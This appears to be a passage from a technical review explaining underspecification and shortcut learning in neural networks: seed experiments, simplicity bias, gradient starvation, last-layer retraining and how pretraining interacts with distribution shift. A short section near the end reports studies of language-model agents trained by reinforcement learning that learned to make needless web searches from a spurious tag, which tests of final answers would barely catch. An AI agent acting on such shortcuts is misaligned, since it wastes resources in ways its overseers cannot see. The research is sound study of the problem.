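Miller and colleagues reviewed the vision cases from the seed experiments and found "no clear contradiction" between the two papers. They agreed that accuracy varies substantially under some image corruptions and accepted the retinal result. But they noted that ObjectNet accuracy is still broadly predictable from ImageNet accuracy, and that the skin analysis had not corrected for testing four skin types. (The simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, giving 0.12.)

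That seems right to us, partly because the two papers compare models at different scales. The line describes models whose accuracies differ widely, while the seed experiments compare models with nearly identical held-out accuracy. If the deployment accuracies in a plot had a standard deviation of 10 points, and seeds contributed a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the line, $R^2$ would still be 0.9975. With the 2.4 points seen on pixelated photographs, it would be about 0.94. The line can therefore fit nearly perfectly even when seeds differ by enough to matter to users.

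The line is not evidence for misspecification either, because it shows that models lose accuracy in a regular way but not why. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to CIFAR-10 images without further training, so nothing in their training favoured the original test set over the re-collected one. Their accuracy still dropped on the re-collected set, but by less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from what models learn from the CIFAR-10 training data and partly from the new images being harder.

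The line also has clear exceptions, such as Camelyon17, in which a network has to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training distribution ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. This is a very clear case of underspecification, because some of the models worked there. The variation persisted when they averaged each model over ten runs, so it came from the choice of model as well as from the seed.

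Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for the line much more widely, fine-tuning over 31,000 networks and testing them on 172 pairs of training and deployment datasets. Only some pairs gave a clear rising line. In others, models with nearly the same training accuracy differed in deployment (a vertical line), all models did badly in deployment (a low horizontal line), or there was no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the vertical line appeared only because the training task was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If that were the reason, the same networks should have done best on every dataset, but the ranking looked largely random from one pair to the next. They never saw a falling line, in which higher training accuracy goes with lower deployment accuracy.

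One would expect a structural conflict to produce a falling line. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such lines and explained how earlier studies could have missed them. (They call the cause "misspecification", but they describe a structural conflict.) They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, versions with higher training accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. But when they pooled the networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, a vertical line replaced the falling ones, so the same data could be mistaken for evidence of pure underspecification.

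Teney and colleagues also found falling patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. The usual practice of keeping only the models with the best held-out accuracy would hide such patterns, because it discards models that have lower training accuracy but do better in deployment. However, the ordinarily trained Camelyon17 classifiers differed little in training accuracy, so if the margin $\varepsilon$ is wide enough to ignore those differences, the case counts as underspecification.

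Later work has identified several conditions under which the line breaks:

- Noisy labels can reverse it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on digits whose colour was spuriously related to the label. With few wrong labels, training and deployment accuracy rose together, but with many, higher training accuracy went with lower deployment accuracy. The reversal did not occur if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.
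- The benchmark may not test the shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, which suggests that those datasets are poor tests of shortcut learning.
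- An average can hide it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of deployment examples on which the more accurate models did worse. Some groups made up over half of the test set. A search like this could pick up some examples by chance, so it matters that the groups were semantically coherent. The researchers also separated out examples that were simply hard to classify, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

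So a tight line is good evidence about the models and shift plotted, but weak evidence about the whole set of near-optimal models or about other shifts.

### Looking for a predictor that works

Retraining with different random seeds samples the predictors that training tends to return. To rule out misspecification, one needs a predictor in the model class that does well in deployment, and any method of finding it will do. The obvious way is to train the same architecture on deployment data and test it on fresh examples from the same source. If it does well, the class contains a good predictor, so misspecification did not cause the original failure. If it does poorly, the class may contain no good predictor, but the training may also have used too few examples or a poor optimizer.

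Success on deployment data doesn't rule out a structural conflict, because the new predictor may do badly on the original training distribution. Miller and colleagues simulated such a case with two classes of data points whose centres move in deployment. Adding 50 or 100 examples from a distribution closer to the deployment one made linear classifiers better in deployment but worse on the training distribution. The two distributions had different best linear classifiers.

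Training on both distributions together is more informative. If one network is near-optimal on the training distribution and also good enough on the deployment distribution, the original failure was underspecification. For classifiers, the sum of the network's errors on the two distributions is also an upper bound on $\lambda$, the summed error of the ideal joint hypothesis. A less demanding variant retrains only the last layer on a small balanced dataset. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) cites work reporting that this can restore robustness.

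A very flexible network can pass the joint test on images from two hospitals even if no single rule suits both. If the images differ in their staining, a network trained on both sets can use the stain to identify the hospital and then apply a separate rule to each. The failure then counts as underspecification by the definitions above, even though nothing in the first hospital's data alone would lead training to the second rule.

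Writing down the weights by hand avoids the optimizer. In the two-feature problem, for example, the weights $(1, 0)$ were enough to rule out both misspecification and structural conflict. The approach works best for tasks with a known algorithm, such as arithmetic, because nobody knows how to write down the weights of a network that recognizes cows. One also has to check the constructed predictor's training risk to rule out a structural conflict.

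D'Amour and colleagues used a method between construction and ordinary training to study genetic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from a person's genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model needs only one from each cluster, and the choice hardly affects how well it fits the training data. The researchers built 1,000 models of eye pressure using different choices of variants from the clusters. The models performed about equally well on a held-out, mostly British group, but their performance varied far more on people outside it. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the mostly British group and no better on the other.

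Enlarging the model class is the easiest experiment to run but perhaps the hardest to interpret. If misspecification caused the failure, a larger class should reduce it. But a larger architecture also has a different inductive bias, so it could do better simply because training returns a different member of the near-optimal set. In practice, developers often change the data too. BiT scored 52.0% on ObjectNet and ResNet-50 only 25.9%, but BiT had both a larger architecture and 300 million more images, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and data. The standard deviation between BiT's seeds on ObjectNet was also more than twice ResNet-50's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capacity was the only problem.

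If the failure doesn't shrink with a larger model class, misspecification becomes less likely, though even the larger class may be too small. Extra capacity can also make the failure worse. The same 2025 paper on domain adaptation cites 2020 research on why having more parameters than the data require increases reliance on spurious correlations.

Shrinking the model class can be more revealing. D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamps from the kidney-injury model's inputs, and its held-out performance stayed the same. This preliminary result suggests that the near-optimal set already contained predictors that ignored the timestamps. If the timestamps had been necessary for the best training performance, as in a structural conflict, removing them should have lowered performance.

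### When every seed fails in the same way

It is tempting to conclude that if a hundred seeds all fail alike, the architecture must be incapable of the task. The two-feature problem shows why this doesn't follow. In training the two features are equal, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, and their difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ never moves from its initial value. Training ends when the weights sum to 1, at

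$$w_1 = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

The deployment error, $4w_2^2\,\mathbb E_{\text{dep}}[x_1^2]$, is then $(1-d)^2\,\mathbb E_{\text{dep}}[x_1^2]$. If each initial weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the deployment error will be between 0.94 and 1.06 times the mean square of $x_1$ in about 95% of runs. Predicting zero for every input would do about as well. The seed test would show a severe failure that hardly varies between seeds, even though underspecification causes the whole error.

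Trying several architectures is only a partial safeguard. Teney and colleagues note that convolutional networks and vision transformers have similar failure modes, although they process images quite differently. They add that different architectures can share an inductive bias that comes from the optimizer or a preference for simple features.

A better safeguard is to train the networks to differ. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several copies of a network at once and penalized any two copies that responded to the same small changes in the input. On its own, this penalty could produce copies that differ only on unnatural inputs, such as images with isolated altered pixels, so a second penalty kept each copy sensitive to the kinds of variation that occur in natural images. The copies learned predictive features that ordinary training ignored.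 When trained to answer questions about pictures, three networks gave the same answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different visual clues.

This method can reveal underspecification that a seed test misses, but it can't rule it out, because the penalties cover only some of the ways predictors can differ. It also doesn't identify the right predictor, which takes deployment examples or knowledge of the task, and the quality of that information matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a dataset on which validation scores computed with the true labels of a misleading feature could still be used to choose the model that generalized best. When the labels came from an automated method, choosing by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

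### What the weights can express and what training can reach

The diagnosis also depends on how one defines the hypothesis class. So far it has meant every predictor that some setting of the weights can *express*, as in *Predicting is not Understanding*. It could instead include only the predictors that the training procedure can *reach* from the available data, given its optimizer and distribution of initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues lean towards the second definition when they define underspecification by the predictors that a pipeline could return.

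The answer can depend on whether the class of predictors includes everything the network can express or only what training can reach. If gradient descent on the two-feature problem starts with both weights at exactly zero, it can reach only $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which fails in deployment. The failure is then underspecification among expressible predictors but misspecification among reachable ones, because the only reachable predictor is a bad one. The second verdict, unlike the first, also depends on the initial weights. If they were drawn with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.01, about 4% of runs would end with a deployment error below a hundredth of the mean square of $x_1$. The reachable class would then contain good predictors, although neither the architecture nor the training data had changed.

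The more useful reading depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer considering a larger architecture needs to know which solutions the current one can express, while one considering another hundred training runs needs to know which solutions the current training procedure can reach. Writing weights by hand shows only that the architecture can express a solution. Training a network successfully on both distributions shows that the optimizer can find a solution when given data from both, but not that it would find one from the original training data. Only retraining on the original data tests that, and even if many runs fail, a different initialization or optimizer might succeed.

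## Why do networks learn shortcuts when a better feature also fits the data?

When the animal and the background both predict the training labels, the labels don't determine which one a network will use, so its reliance on the background must come from the inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues call such reliance *shortcut learning*, and define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

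In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the stars were bigger) each predicted the label. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, so it had used location. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

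### Simplicity bias

A common explanation for shortcuts is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to produce simple functions. Researchers had mostly used this tendency to explain why large networks generalize well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it also explains many failures. They built datasets in which a feature is simpler if fewer cuts are needed to separate the two classes. In a linear feature, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so one cut is enough. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

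Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and 49 more complex five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slab features. The networks could therefore learn the slab features, which rules out misspecification. Because these features also fit the training data perfectly, structural conflict is ruled out too.

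Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph, where zero always appeared with a car and one with a truck. Four standard vision networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units, whose inputs have one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and $d-2$ noise coordinates. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate are about $2/\sqrt{k}$ in size, while those on the slab coordinate are still of order $1/(\sqrt{dk}\,\log d)$, close to their random starting values. This is roughly because, in the first step, each weight moves in proportion to its coordinate's correlation with the label, which is strong for the linear coordinate. In the slab coordinate,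 one class occupies both outer bands, and if these are equally common, their contributions to the correlation cancel.

Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while the complex features still predicted all of them. The networks continued to use only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. In the terms used so far, this is mostly estimation error, because a network that used the complex features would have done better on the training distribution as well. The networks scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions.

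It is less clear how far these results extend to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for such an extreme bias came from semi-synthetic datasets, because nobody had a general definition of a feature.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network uses, but not why training stops before the network has learned the others. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) traces this to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. For a label $y = \pm 1$ and a network output $f(x)$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$. Its slope shrinks towards zero as $yf(x)$ grows, so an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no effect on the weights, whichever feature the network relies on to classify it.

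Suppose the features are $x_1 = 3y$ and $x_2 = y$ in every training example, and that $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Gradient descent from zero changes $w_1$ three times as fast as $w_2$, so $w_1 = 3w_2$ throughout, and

$$y f(x) = 3w_1 + w_2 = 10w_2.$$

When $yf(x)$ reaches 5, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.3% and learning has nearly stopped, but $w_2$ is only 0.5. If $x_2$ had been the only feature, $w_2$ would have needed to reach 5 to give the same confidence. If $x_1$ changes sign in deployment, $yf(x)$ becomes $-4.5 + 0.5 = -4$, and the network gives the wrong answer every time with 98% confidence.

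Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation happens in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly. In one experiment, they moved two curved groups of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network's curved decision boundary then became almost straight, and longer training, a different optimizer and the usual regularizers all failed to restore the curve.

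Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men. Accuracy on blond men rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The penalty only works when the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut, such as the blond men here. The two-feature example above has none, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ would still grow in the ratio of 3 to 1 under any penalty on the output.

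### Simple for which network?

In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) disputed that networks always learn the simpler solution. They sorted small colour photographs into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel to the red, green and blue ones. The new channel contained noise plus a fixed pattern whose sign indicated the label, so a linear classifier could predict the label from that channel alone. A fully connected network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks used it in some versions of the experiment, but in others they used only the photographs, even though this made them less accurate on held-out data.

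The versions differed only in which pattern carried the label. An untrained network's output is more sensitive to some patterns than to others, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured this sensitivity by averaging over random initial weights. The convolutional networks used the extra channel only when it contained one of the patterns they were most sensitive to. The decision boundary was equally simple in every case, so its simplicity can't explain the difference. The researchers chose the noise levels to make the switch between the two behaviours clear, so the result shows that networks can learn a complex solution over a simpler one, but not how often they do.

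In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the simplicity bias of networks by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. They trained networks on images that combined a digit with a photograph. A network with the usual activation function, the ReLU, relied on the digit, the simpler feature, and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function optimized for the photographs, the same architecture relied on the photograph much more. But optimizing that function required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and with enough training the network drifted back to relying mainly on the digit.

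Across more than 20 datasets, Teney and colleagues found that ReLUs were close to the best choice for image classification, but not for regression, tabular data or modular arithmetic. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, one shared learned activation function gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU. These were small, fully connected networks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of much larger models that OpenAI trained on images and text. They measured simplicity bias by how sensitive a model was to coarse features relative to fine ones. A stronger bias was associated with higher accuracy under ordinary distribution shifts, and a weaker one with more resistance to adversarial changes. Removing the simplicity bias would therefore be a poor general remedy for shortcuts, since the simpler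 predictor seems to be better under many shifts.

### A correlation of 95% and one of 100%

Much of the work on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) are exceptions. A predictor that uses only the background is therefore wrong 5% of the time on the training distribution, while one that identifies the bird perfectly is never wrong. If the margin $\varepsilon$ is under five percentage points, the background predictor is not near-optimal. Without the 240 exceptions, both predictors would be perfect, and nothing in the training data would distinguish them.

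In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same architecture on both versions and on a third with uninformative backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst, was 91.9% with uninformative backgrounds, 73.8% with a correlation of 95%, and 38.4% with a correlation of 100%.

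The 5% of exceptions helped a lot but did not solve the problem, because the shortcut still fits the training data almost as well as the better feature. A network that gets a quarter of the exceptions wrong loses 1.25 points of accuracy on the training distribution. It can also memorize the exceptions it has seen, as the networks in Shah's experiment apparently did.

Kirichenko and colleagues then showed the same networks birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was about 94% in all three cases, even for the network that had never seen an exception. So that network could recognize birds well, but the background had too much influence on its answer. The ability to recognize birds may have come from pretraining, since all the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

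To check this, the researchers trained networks from scratch on stacked images like Shah's, with an easy pair of digits on top and a harder image below. When the top digit predicted every training label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the features from just before the network's output. This classifier could identify the lower image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the top digit predicted only 99% of the training labels, the classifier could identify even the cars and trucks almost as well as it could using features from a network trained without the shortcut. The networks therefore learned the harder feature when only one example in a hundred contradicted the shortcut, though they did not always rely on it.

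### Retraining the last layer

Based on these findings, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a repair that takes little compute, called deep feature reweighting. It keeps the trained network except for the last layer, and fits a new last layer to a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
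|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The results on the two image tasks are strong evidence against misspecification, because the same architecture with a different last layer does well on every group. The gains on the two language tasks are smaller.

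It is less clear whether the original failures were due to underspecification. On Waterbirds, the repaired network is 3.9 points worse than the original on the training distribution, so it wouldn't count as near-optimal with a margin of one point. A network that identified birds perfectly would be best on both distributions, but no real network does, and the background helps on the training distribution when the bird is hard to make out. Some of the apparent underspecification may therefore be a mild structural conflict.

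Last-layer retraining also has limits. When an object's texture and shape disagree, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify it by texture. A standard network followed the shape only 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also requires knowing what the misleading feature is, so that the balanced dataset can be assembled.

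### Training predictors to disagree

If nobody knows in advance which feature is misleading, one can train several predictors that use different features and choose among them later. An ordinary ensemble is not enough, because its members share the same simplicity bias. Lee and colleagues instead gave one network two output layers, or heads. Both heads learn to predict the training labels, while a penalty pushes their predictions on unlabelled deployment images towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer. The researchers then label a few of the images on which the heads disagree most and keep the more accurate head.

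On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training data, the chosen head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave 36.0%, so most of the improvement came from making the heads differ. On the stacked digits and photographs, a single label was enough to identify the better head.

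The method needs unlabelled images in which the two features predict different labels. It also performed much worse on the original CelebA data, where the correlation is imperfect. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, while an older method that trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong reached 81.1%.

Two heads may also be too few. Teney and colleagues argue that real images contain far more than two predictive features, and that a method limited to two models would do badly on their test images, which have four. The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* can train many predictors at once, penalizing them for responding to the same small changes in the input.

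### When the best predictor needs the shortcut

The hope in all these methods is that a better predictor fits the training data about as well as the shortcut does. Ink marks beside skin lesions are different because the doctor who drew them had examined the patient, so the ink can carry information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image lacks.

Suppose 30% of lesions look ambiguous, 60% of these are cancerous, and any network can classify the other 70% correctly. Doctors draw ink marks on 80% of the cancerous ambiguous lesions and 20% of the benign ones. The best predictor that ignores ink calls every ambiguous lesion cancerous and is wrong on 12% of all images. A predictor that calls marked ambiguous lesions cancerous and unmarked ones benign is wrong on only 6%. In a clinic where nobody draws marks, it would call every ambiguous lesion benign, missing every cancer among them and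 raising its error to 18%.

In this example, removing a point of error in deployment adds a point of error in training. If users can tolerate up to 15% error and the margin is one point, no near-optimal predictor is acceptable, so this is a structural conflict. Cropping out the ink would help, but it would worsen the score on the held-out test.

Some medical shortcuts are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain and then fail on untreated patients. This is underspecification if the lung is always clear enough to diagnose. If some collapses are hard to see, the drain adds information, and the case is partly a structural conflict.

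Colored MNIST, a standard benchmark, has a structural conflict because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, though papers that use it don't usually describe it that way. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues report that ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images. Spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%, but training accuracy was only 70.0%, well below what colour alone would achieve. The method succeeded by leaving the set of near-optimal predictors, and the researchers could tell how much training accuracy to give up only because the benchmark lets them tune their settings on the test distribution.

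### Shortcuts in language models

Fine-tuned language models can learn a similar shortcut. In an experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. A model fine-tuned on these reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared.

In agents, a shortcut can change the steps taken to reach an answer without changing the answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems, so the tag predicted whether a search would help just as well as the question's subject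 did.

After training, the researchers added the tag to mathematics problems. A tag that looked like a web-index label raised the rate of searches on a set of school-level problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the problem.

Attaching code-like tags to the mathematics problems in training caused no comparable rise in the use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how much the agents had learned. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems. The wording of the tags also mattered, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the researchers attached the code-like tags to the factual questions instead. All the tags fitted the training data equally well, so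 the effect of wording probably reflects associations that the model already had from pretraining.

Rewarding only correct answers gave the agents little incentive to avoid needless searches. Yang and colleagues added a second language model to judge the tool calls and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. The tag then had almost no effect on how often the agents searched, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall.

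## Does large-scale pretraining settle what the training data leaves open?

Before putting a network to practical use, developers usually *pretrain* it on a large and varied dataset, then *fine-tune* it, which means continuing the training on a dataset for the task at hand that is often orders of magnitude smaller. Fine-tuning therefore starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes language model training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights that the previous phase produced.

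Fine-tuning data can be as ambiguous as any other training data. If every cow is photographed on grass and every camel on sand, a network can label the photographs correctly using either the animal or the background, regardless of its pretraining. But a network pretrained on millions of other photographs may be more likely to rely on the animal.

If fine-tuning can adjust every weight, pretraining changes only where the optimizer starts, not the hypothesis class or the near-optimal set for the fine-tuning data. It therefore can't fix misspecification, and it can't fix a structural conflict as long as fine-tuning still ends in the near-optimal set. It could fix underspecification by leading the optimizer to a better member of that set. Whether it does depends on how much of the starting point survives fine-tuning.

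### What gradient descent keeps from its starting point

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, answered this exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss. The inputs $x$ are vectors of $d$ numbers, the labels $y$ are $\pm1$, and the loss is

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right).$$

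The theorem makes two assumptions. All the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions, so there are some directions in which the training data never vary. The loss also has to attain a minimum. Then gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$, with a suitable learning rate, converges to

$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the data, and the second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$.

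The proof uses the fact that the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every training input lies in $W$, so every step of gradient descent does too, and the part of the weights outside $W$ never changes. Inside $W$ the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

Suppose each input has three coordinates, the third is zero in every daytime photograph, and the training set contains only daytime photographs. The data then determine the first two weights, while the third keeps its initial value, which has no effect until the classifier is used at night. In the two-feature problem, where the features were always equal in the training data, training never changes the difference between the weights. Pretrained weights of $(0.5, -0.5)$ would end at $(1, 0)$, the one solution that works in deployment.

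Two classifiers with different starting points thus make identical predictions on every input in $W$ and can differ only outside it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that pretraining should help only when deployment includes out-of-support inputs. In this setting, perfect training leaves only one possible behaviour on inputs in $W$, so a failure there must come from misspecification or a structural conflict rather than underspecification.

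The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which requires some overlap between the classes. If a linear classifier can separate them perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. This excludes the purest shortcut problems, in which a feature predicts every label. In those problems, the part of the weights outside $W$ still stays fixed, but the part inside grows without limit, so the starting point gradually loses its influence on most inputs. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum. A network that stops slightly short may still depend on its starting point for inputs that were rare but not absent in training. Finally, deep networks are not linear in their inputs, so for them the theorem only provides predictions to test.

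### Effective robustness

Pretrained networks are often more accurate on every distribution, so a simple comparison of deployment accuracy would exaggerate how much pretraining helps with a shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead used *effective robustness*, a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues (2020). It starts from the straight line that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy in deployment. One fits the line to networks trained from scratch, then measures how far a pretrained network $f$ lies above it:

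$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{dep}}(f) - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{train}}(f)) + b\right).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the line's slope and intercept, and $\Phi$, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, reverses the rescaling of the axes. If the line predicts 60% from a network's training accuracy and the network scores 65%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. A clearly positive value suggests underspecification in the networks trained from scratch, since another network fits the training distribution equally well but does better in deployment.

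The researchers evaluated 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 that other developers had pretrained on different data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects. On ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of the original test set, none of the pretrained networks exceeded 1.80 points. The largest network had a billion parameters and had been pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, so a lack of scale is unlikely to explain the ImageNet-V2 result.

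Miller and colleagues had seen the same inconsistency. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for small labelled photographs and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs taken at camera locations not in the training data. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset where deployment accuracy varied widely, ImageNet pretraining did not make deployment accuracy more predictable from training accuracy.

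### Old inputs in new proportions, and new inputs

To find out what separates these cases, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ImageNet to create four artificial distribution shifts. They trained a vision transformer from scratch on each and compared it with two pretrained transformers of the same size, fine-tuned in several ways.

| Shift | Training images | Deployment images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
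|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | The ratio is reversed | Close to zero |
| New tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The first two shifts are in-support and the last two are out-of-support. The results match the theorem's prediction, although the networks are far from linear.

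Two exceptions suggest that the boundary is gradual. In one, the researchers gave 90% of the training images a class-specific tint instead of 50%, and pretraining did improve robustness. They suggest that this shift is close to an out-of-support one, because few training images contradict the misleading tint, and that pretraining helps a network generalize from those few. They relate this to Tu and colleagues (2020), who attributed the robustness of pretrained language models to better generalization from rare counterexamples. The result fits the coverage argument that a good training score guarantees less as the density ratio grows.

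In the other exception, a network that started out robust stayed fairly robust to the misleading tint when it was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or few passes through the data. It stayed robust because fine-tuning stopped before it reached the near-optimal set, and it was generally less accurate on both distributions than a network fine-tuned with better settings.

Natural shifts mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so the researchers split three shifted datasets into in-support and out-of-support parts. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to distinguish its images from ImageNet's, and used the output to estimate how likely each image was under the two distributions. An image counted as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted dataset. Pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support images in ImageNet Sketch and in ImageNet-R,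 a collection of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. This held after the researchers reweighted the images so that both parts were equally difficult for networks trained from scratch.

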